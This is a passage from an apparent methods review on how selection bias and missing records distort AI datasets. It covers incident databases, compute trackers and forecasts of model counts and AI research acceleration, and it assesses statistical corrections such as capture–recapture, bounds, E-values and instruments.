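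Researchers have long used the method on workplace injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared registers of 70,063 and 44,075 injuries, with 31,189 injuries appearing in both. The formula gives about 16,100 injuries missing from both. The researchers estimated 13,522 after adjusting for workers' age, sex and country of birth, and found that under-reporting was 50% higher among people in insecure jobs than among those in standard employment. A similar analysis of AI harms could show which victims the databases miss most often.

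The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. When it raises that chance, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway. When the police and the labour inspectorate learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it too, and records the death as work-related on the death certificate.

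AI incident databases have the same problem, because they rely on the news. Suppose AI causes 10,000 harms and newspapers report 1,000 of them. One database records 300 of the reported harms, another independently records 500, and 150 appear in both. The formula then gives 1,000, which is the correct number of reported harms but only a tenth of the true total.

The databases also copy from one another. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the three, they could match some records by a shared AI Incident Database number or a link to the same article. In an extreme case from aviation accident research, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) reports that a planned capture–recapture estimate was impossible because the team had already merged both comparison lists into its own dataset.

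Missed matches push the estimate in the other direction. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to group records of the same incident and told it to keep records apart when unsure, because wrongly merging two incidents would erase one. That is sensible for building a list, but in a capture–recapture estimate each missed match makes the overlap look smaller and the total larger. If an analyst found only 40 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 2,500 to 3,750.

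*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, strongly recommends using at least three lists, because analysts can't tell from two whether the lists depend on each other. Only one study in the review had used three. There are three large AI incident databases, so analysts could estimate the dependence between each pair. They would still have to assume that nothing links all three, and that assumption fails because all three rely on the news. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tried the method on AI agents' activity logs. It worked in some conditions but failed without warning when the logs missed the same actions.

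Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues nearly had the data for one, since they collected 602 candidate records through 17 kinds of source and found 115 duplicates. They decided that they couldn't use the duplicates to work out how many events had gone undisclosed, because the sources overlapped and were not random samples.

A better second list would come from outside the press, such as from court records or companies' own reports, but it may barely overlap with the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. When only a few cases overlap, adding or removing one or two can change the estimate greatly.

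### Bounds on the answer

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that makes no assumption about the missing cases and reports every answer they allow. Suppose a share *s* of the recorded cases has some feature, and a fraction *q* of all cases is missing. At one extreme no missing case has the feature, and at the other they all do, so the true share lies between

(1 − *q*)*s* and (1 − *q*)*s* + *q*

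In the Agent Incident Registry, real harm occurred in 33% of the records in which an AI system acted. If the registry had missed a tenth of all events in which an AI system acted, the true share would lie between 29% and 39%. If it had missed half, the range would be 16% to 66%. The width of the range always equals the share of events missing, *q*, so collecting more records narrows the range only if it reduces *q*.

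If fewer than half the compute figures are missing, the median can still be bounded, but the average can't, because a missing training run could be of any size. In 2023 Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models. If the other 26 were all larger than the known ones, the median of the 70 would lie between the 35th and 36th known figures, counting from the smallest. If they were all smaller, it would lie between the 9th and 10th. This range is wide, but it holds whatever the developers' reasons for secrecy.

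Bounding true growth requires assuming a limit on how much the inclusion probability changed. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If, for illustration, the inclusion probability rose or fell by at most a factor of 1.5 between the two years, true growth was between 4% and 133%. With a limit of 1.6, the range would include a small decline.

Kumar and colleagues applied bounds to a different uncertainty in their data. They had marked 113 records as debatable because it wasn't clear whether the AI system itself had acted. They put the share of real harm at 33%, but it could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%, depending on how the debatable records are classified. This range covers disagreement about the records they have, and the range for missing events could be much wider.

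Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, divide expected loss into the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm, and the size of the harm. They expect the second to rise with automation because fewer people are in a position to stop a mistake. To test this, they want data on more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, and on the number of systems in use. Because the AI Incident Database favours highly visible events, they would put bounds on the result that widen with the fraction of incidents that went unreported. They leave the data analysis to future work.

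They also recommend the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another,

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

Suppose highly automated systems cause harm twice as often as others, and a sceptic thinks this is because reckless companies automate more. To explain the whole ratio of 2, recklessness would have to be 3.41 times as common among the highly automated systems and also make harm 3.41 times as likely. Together these would produce a ratio of 3.41² / (2 × 3.41 − 1), or about 2, even if automation had no effect on harm.

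The E-value addresses confounding, where a hidden factor affects both automation and harm, and it can be misleading about selection bias. If the database were twice as likely to include a harm when the system was highly automated, it would show a ratio of 2 even if there were no true difference. Journalists may well favour stories such as driverless car crashes by that much, so an analyst who quoted 3.41, the E-value for a ratio of 2, would make the result look more robust to selection bias than it is.

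### Changing how people collect the data

A study's design can remove a bias that no later calculation can remove. For estimates of algorithmic progress, Whitfill suggests experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms. A lottery could, for example, let half of a group of developers train on twice as much data. In the simplified equation for loss, doubling the data would cut the loss by about 23% if β were 0.37, the experimental figure, and by about 3% if it were 0.04, the figure from published models, so a modest lottery could distinguish the two. The small retraining experiments since 2025 follow the same principle by fixing compute or data, but nobody has run one at the scale of a frontier model.

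Whitfill's alternative is an instrument, an outside event that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. With two groups of developers, one of which the event affected, the estimate is

β = −(difference in average ln *L*) / (difference in average ln *D*)

If the affected group trained on twice as much data and had a loss 23% lower, β would be 0.256 / 0.693, or 0.37. Good instruments are hard to find. US export controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, but also give them a reason to find more efficient algorithms, which would invalidate the comparison. Srivastava and Sah suggest instruments for automation, such as the date when cloud machine-learning services reached a country, but these could fail in the same way if the services also made systems more reliable.

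Fixed panels keep the same models or sources over time. METR partly did this by re-measuring some of its models on its revised tasks. For incidents, an analyst could count only those reported by a fixed list of newspapers, which is stricter than requiring an English report, though those newspapers might still write more about AI over time.

When a dataset's method changes, researchers can join the two parts of the series by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose the OECD had run both classifiers on the news of November 2024, and the old one had found 200 incidents and the new one 300. Multiplying the earlier counts by 1.5 would put them on the new scale, provided the old classifier had always missed the same share of incidents.

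Records of what a selection rule excluded let others measure its effect. Kumar and colleagues kept a separate file of 52 leads that lacked a usable source, about a tenth as many as they accepted. Allmendinger and colleagues published the number of incidents that dropped out at each step, so readers can see that malicious use nearly vanished from the matched set. Arena's counts of private variants would be similarly useful if published.

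Researchers can correct for reporting lag using dated snapshots, which are complete copies of a dataset saved at regular intervals. Suppose the copy from the end of 2024 shows 200 incidents for that year, and the copy from the end of 2025 shows 240 for 2024 and 300 for 2025. The later copy alone shows growth of 25%. But late additions raised the 2024 count by 20% in a year, so the 2025 count will probably reach 360 by the end of 2026, which would make the true growth in records 50%. This calculation assumes that late additions arrive at the same pace each year, and a special search for old cases would break this assumption.

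The snapshots also need a label showing which date they use. Among incidents with both a database date and a date when the harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues found that the database date was typically 117 days later, and more than 485 days later in a quarter of cases. Counting harms by when they started would therefore move many of them to an earlier year.

### Which method suits which dataset

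| Method | Where it fits | What it needs | Use on AI data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Arena votes; harms with a near-complete outside list, such as car crashes | Known probabilities above zero | Arena reweights its votes; Kumar and colleagues standardised agent incidents |
| Heckman's two steps | Tracker entries without a compute figure | A variable that affects disclosure and not compute | No known use |
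| Truncated regression | Lists with a strict size cut-off | The cut-off and the right error distribution | No known use |
| Capture–recapture | Incidents with a second source outside the press | Independent lists and accurate matching | Tried on agents' logs by Theodoro; no known estimate for incidents |
| Manski bounds | Shares, medians and growth rates in any dataset | A limit on how much is missing | Applied to disputed labels by Kumar and colleagues; proposed for missing incidents by Srivastava and Sah |
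| E-value | Comparisons of risk between kinds of system | Confounding as the main worry | Proposed by Srivastava and Sah |
| Controlled experiments | Algorithmic progress | Enough compute to retrain models | Applied to small models |
| Instruments | Algorithmic progress; effects of automation | An outside event with a single effect | Proposed by Whitfill and by Srivastava and Sah |
| Fixed panels | Benchmarks; incident counts | The same models or sources every year | Partly applied by METR |
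| Records of exclusions | All datasets | Staff time | Applied by Allmendinger and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues |
| Dated snapshots | Trackers and incident databases | Regular saved copies | Epoch AI compared two copies of its tracker |

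## Effects on forecasts of AI progress and risk

Forecasters seldom use any of these corrections. Whether that matters depends on what they want to predict, because the same dataset can produce a good forecast for the largest AI models and a poor one for ordinary models.

### Counts of large models

Some laws apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so regulators need to know how many models will pass that level. Kumar and Manning forecast that 165 models will do so by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP they forecast 81, with an interval of 45 to 148.

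They first project the computing power available for AI, which in their central case grows about 4.1 times a year. They assume that developers spend 40% of it on training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes and count how many models it pays for. The division follows a rule that they fitted to notable models from 2017 to 2023:

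share of compute used by models of size *m* or less = (*m* / size of the largest model)^*k*

The fitted values of *k* lay between about 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size use 9%. The smaller models together use a tenth as much compute as the larger ones, but each needs only a tenth as much, so the two groups contain the same number of models. In general, each tenfold step down in size multiplies the number of models by 10^(1 − *k*).

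The notable list is missing many small models, which makes the fitted *k* too high and the forecast too low. Kumar and Manning therefore call their medians lower bounds. Their 90% intervals account for uncertainty about *k*, the growth of compute and the size of the largest model, but not for the models missing from the list. They advise planners to use the whole interval, because its upper end is less likely than the median to be too low.

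They also tried lower values of *k* as a correction. The table compares the result with other changes they made to the forecast.

| Change | Above 10^25, end of 2028 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| *k* between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 | 113 | 26 |
| Compute grows about 3.7× a year | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| Compute grows about 4.9× a year | 195 | 101 | 41 |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 221 | 105 | 40 |

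The paper's results for *k* between 0.7 and 0.9 are identical to those in the last row, which is probably a copying error. The correct median for 10^25 is presumably between 165 and 359.

For 10^25 FLOP, correcting for selection changes the forecast more than anything else in the table. For 10^27, the correction changes the median by one model, while changing the assumed growth in compute moves it from 15 to 41. The median forecast has only three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, so a model at 10^27 will still be fairly close to the frontier and will probably cost enough to qualify as notable. Someone forecasting models of that size can ignore the notability criteria and focus on growth in compute.

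Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of *k*. In spring 2025 there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. There were at least 324 above 10^23, of which 84 were notable and had a compute figure. If nearly all of the 30 were among those 84, and each tenfold step down in compute multiplies the number of models by *r*, then the number above 10^23 is 30 × (1 + *r* + *r*²). A total of 84 gives *r* = 0.93 and *k* = 1.03, in the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning fitted. A total of 324 gives *r* = 2.67 and *k* = 0.57. These values are approximate because the totals combine several years in which the frontier moved, but they suggest that the lower range of *k* is more accurate.

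Epoch AI's own forecast, from May 2025, is for about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its conservative scenario has 61 models by 2030 and its aggressive scenario has 528. Kumar and Manning forecast a similar number, 24, for the end of 2026, but only 47 for the end of 2027, when Epoch AI expects 80. Both forecasts start from notable models with known compute, so their agreement on 2026 is not evidence that the list is complete.

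Epoch AI suspects a fourfold undercount of models well below the frontier, which would make little difference to its forecast for 2027 but a lot to the one for 2030. It expects the largest training run to grow 4.6-fold a year, so 10^26 FLOP, the frontier in February 2025, would be less than a thousandth of the frontier by 2030. Correcting for the undercount would raise the 2030 forecast from 235 models above 10^26 FLOP to 940, far above even the aggressive scenario. The number of models would then grow about 3.2-fold a year between 2027 and 2030, instead of twofold.

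The same factor would raise Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 from 165 to 660. That is more than twice the upper end of their interval, so planning for the upper end might not be enough.

Early counts fit the forecasts well. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch AI's total was 30, a pace that would lead to about 45 by the end of that year, matching Kumar and Manning's median. But 10^25 was still close to the frontier then, so the match is little evidence of how many smaller models the list lacks. The forecasts of 24 and 30 models above 10^26 FLOP are for the end of December 2026, and any count will have to rely on estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

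Testing the forecast in 2028 will be harder because Epoch AI has since changed its notability criteria. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on the hardware that trained Llama 2-70B. If the most expensive model cost $300 million in September 2025 and that figure grows 2.4-fold a year, 1% of it, the cost threshold for notability, will pass $14 million in mid-2027, or sooner if chips get cheaper. After that, a model just above 10^25 FLOP won't qualify as notable on cost alone. The list of notable models could then fall short of the forecast even if the forecast was right, so a search for every model above 10^25 FLOP, like the one Epoch AI has already done, would be a fairer test.

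The number of models that regulators have to supervise will also differ from these counts. Kumar and Manning note that some developers will never sell their models in the EU, and that the Act may not cover image and video generators. But companies that modify someone else's model may have duties too.

### When AI will automate AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when AI will take over AI research. In November 2026 it moved its forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance that it would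 arrive before 2029 at 50%.

The AI Futures Project's original model fitted a trend to METR's time horizons to predict when AI could replace a company's software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Errors in the human task times have a modest effect on such a forecast. ErnestScribbler found that a large systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which is about five months at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days since 2023. For comparison, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The larger problem is that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace the engineers, or whether any horizon would be enough.

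In August the project added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. It estimates how long the gain (uplift minus one) takes to double and extends that trend. If engineers always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is still correct, but the forecast date is one doubling time too early. If they exaggerate more each year, the estimated doubling time is also too short. In its November update, the project acknowledged that self-reports may be too optimistic.

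Most of the change in November came from an estimate for a single company. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

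METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. They then used six methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Kind of evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line | Fitted trend | July or September 2027 |
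| Extending self-reported uplift exponentially | Fitted trend in self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Fitted trend from one company | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra uplift from each point on the capabilities index | Fitted trend | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Theory | 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of the project's own model that match the 1.7-fold estimate | Estimate from one company | February 2027 |

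The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent, since at least two of them depend directly on Anthropic's data. Studying a leading company is a reasonable way to forecast when the first company will reach that point, much as a top-N list is enough to track the compute frontier. But the estimate is then sensitive to anything unusual about that company's models.

Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the recent growth is catch-up and won't continue. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

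The choice of Anthropic models also affects the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different selections of models. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data well. Two unreleased models on the chart were 1.6–1.7 points ahead of public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress. If the chart included unreleased models only in the most recent year, it would overstate that year's growth by about 6%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

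By a rough calculation, these choices would move a straight-line forecast by less than eight months in either direction, but that is enough to push it from 2027 into 2028. Suppose the September 2027 date assumes progress at 1.9 times the historical rate, with ten months of work left in November 2026. At 1.4 times the historical rate, the same work would take nearly 14 months, until the end of 2027. At 1.1 times, it would take until April 2028, and at 2.9 times, only until late May 2027.

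The February 2027 date is more exposed to errors in METR's estimate. Even under Kokotajlo's August assumptions, AI sped up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 in fewer than 4% of the model's runs. Keeping only runs that match the estimate therefore selects extreme ones, and if the estimate is too high, the date is based on the wrong runs.

A forecaster could instead combine the estimate of 1.7 with the model's earlier forecast, weighting each by its precision. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's median had been 1.3, with 4% of runs above 1.7. METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3, which corresponds to 1.24 to 2.6 for AI's contribution. If that range is treated as a 90% interval, combining the forecast and the estimate on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.4. However, Lifland and colleagues take the mismatch between them as a sign that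 their model was wrong, and a forecaster who agrees should stay closer to 1.7.

Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The most valuable secrets are probably the ones that speed up research most, so the published evidence may understate the acceleration. METR's own conclusion doesn't have this bias, since its staff saw the redacted material.

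Anthropic's public statements may also have been cautious. In August it announced that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. However, Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

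### Incidents per use

Insurers need to know how often AI causes losses, and Trout and colleagues tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. Because no dataset gives an absolute rate, they compared the growth of incidents with the growth of usage between 2023 and 2025. Their incident index averages four series, each with its own biases.

| Series | What it counts | Biases that Trout and colleagues describe |
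|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Publicly reported incidents involving generative AI | Public attention raises the count, and under-reporting of routine failures lowers it |
| OpenAI | Complaints under an EU law, its own content moderation, and reports to a US child-protection centre | Better detection raises the count, which includes duplicates and harms that OpenAI prevented |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts and reports to the same centre | Better detection raises the count, and data for 2023 are missing or zero |
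| Lawsuits | 173 suits over generative AI | Filings depend on the legal market and come mostly from the United States |

The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text that models process, and companies' spending on AI models. It grew about 19-fold over the two years, while incidents grew 3.8-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. When Trout and colleagues removed one or two series at a time, this ratio still fell in 44 of 45 combinations. In the exception, they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only company data with little or nothing for 2023.

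This test shows that the result doesn't depend on any one source, but it can't detect a bias that several sources share. If the chance of recording an incident had halved every year as AI failures became routine, true incidents would have grown about 3.9-fold a year, almost as fast as usage at 4.4-fold. The rate would then have fallen by about a fifth over the two years instead of four-fifths. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting heavily outweighs growing attention in the AI Incident Database. The lawsuits are a useful check because they don't depend on journalists, and they only tripled. But people often sue long after the harm, so lawsuits probably undercount the most recent incidents.

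The size of the fall is also doubtful because the figures are inconsistent with the simple average that Trout and colleagues describe. Removing one of four series from a simple average can raise it by at most a third, but removing the AI Incident Database raises the 2025 figure by 58%, from 3.77 to 5.94. The likely cause is the missing data for 2023, since the index measures every series relative to that year.

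Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12%. If OpenAI also got better at detecting violations, violations per message fell by more than that. Harm per use has probably fallen, but an insurer who cut premiums by 80% based on the index would be taking a large risk.

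### Incidents that company filings leave out

Forecasters could also look for AI risks in companies' financial filings, since companies listed in the United States must tell investors about their material risks. To test how well this works, Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents and the risks in filings into the same 24 types. For half of the 1,901 incidents they could match to filings, the company responsible disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

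Companies left out the relevant risk type for 33% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security flaws, but for 98% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power.

The databases' bias toward large English-speaking companies probably makes companies appear to disclose risks more often than they do. Eight companies accounted for 87% of the incidents whose risk type appeared in filings. They had disclosed the risk beforehand in 54% of their incidents, compared with 17% for the other 137 companies. If the databases covered smaller companies better, the overall share of incidents whose risk was not disclosed beforehand would probably be above half.

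The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Because the study matches disclosures to incidents only by type of risk, a vague warning about AI errors can count as disclosure of a specific failure.

The gap in prior disclosure between system failures and harms to society is much less sensitive to selection. Among the 13 companies with both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points, close to the 61 points for the whole sample, which suggests that differences between companies don't explain most of it. Missing incidents are also unlikely to close the gap. Even if the databases had missed as many harms to society as they recorded, and companies had disclosed the risk in every missing case, the risk would still have gone undisclosed in 49% of the recorded and missing cases combined.

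The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is partly because companies disclosed more. For system failures, the undisclosed share fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. But system failures also became a larger part of the sample, and for harms to society the undisclosed share has barely moved, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. The overall share can't reach zero while companies leave out these risks, even though extending the trend would take it there in about 2028, and it could rise again if journalists began to report more harms to society.
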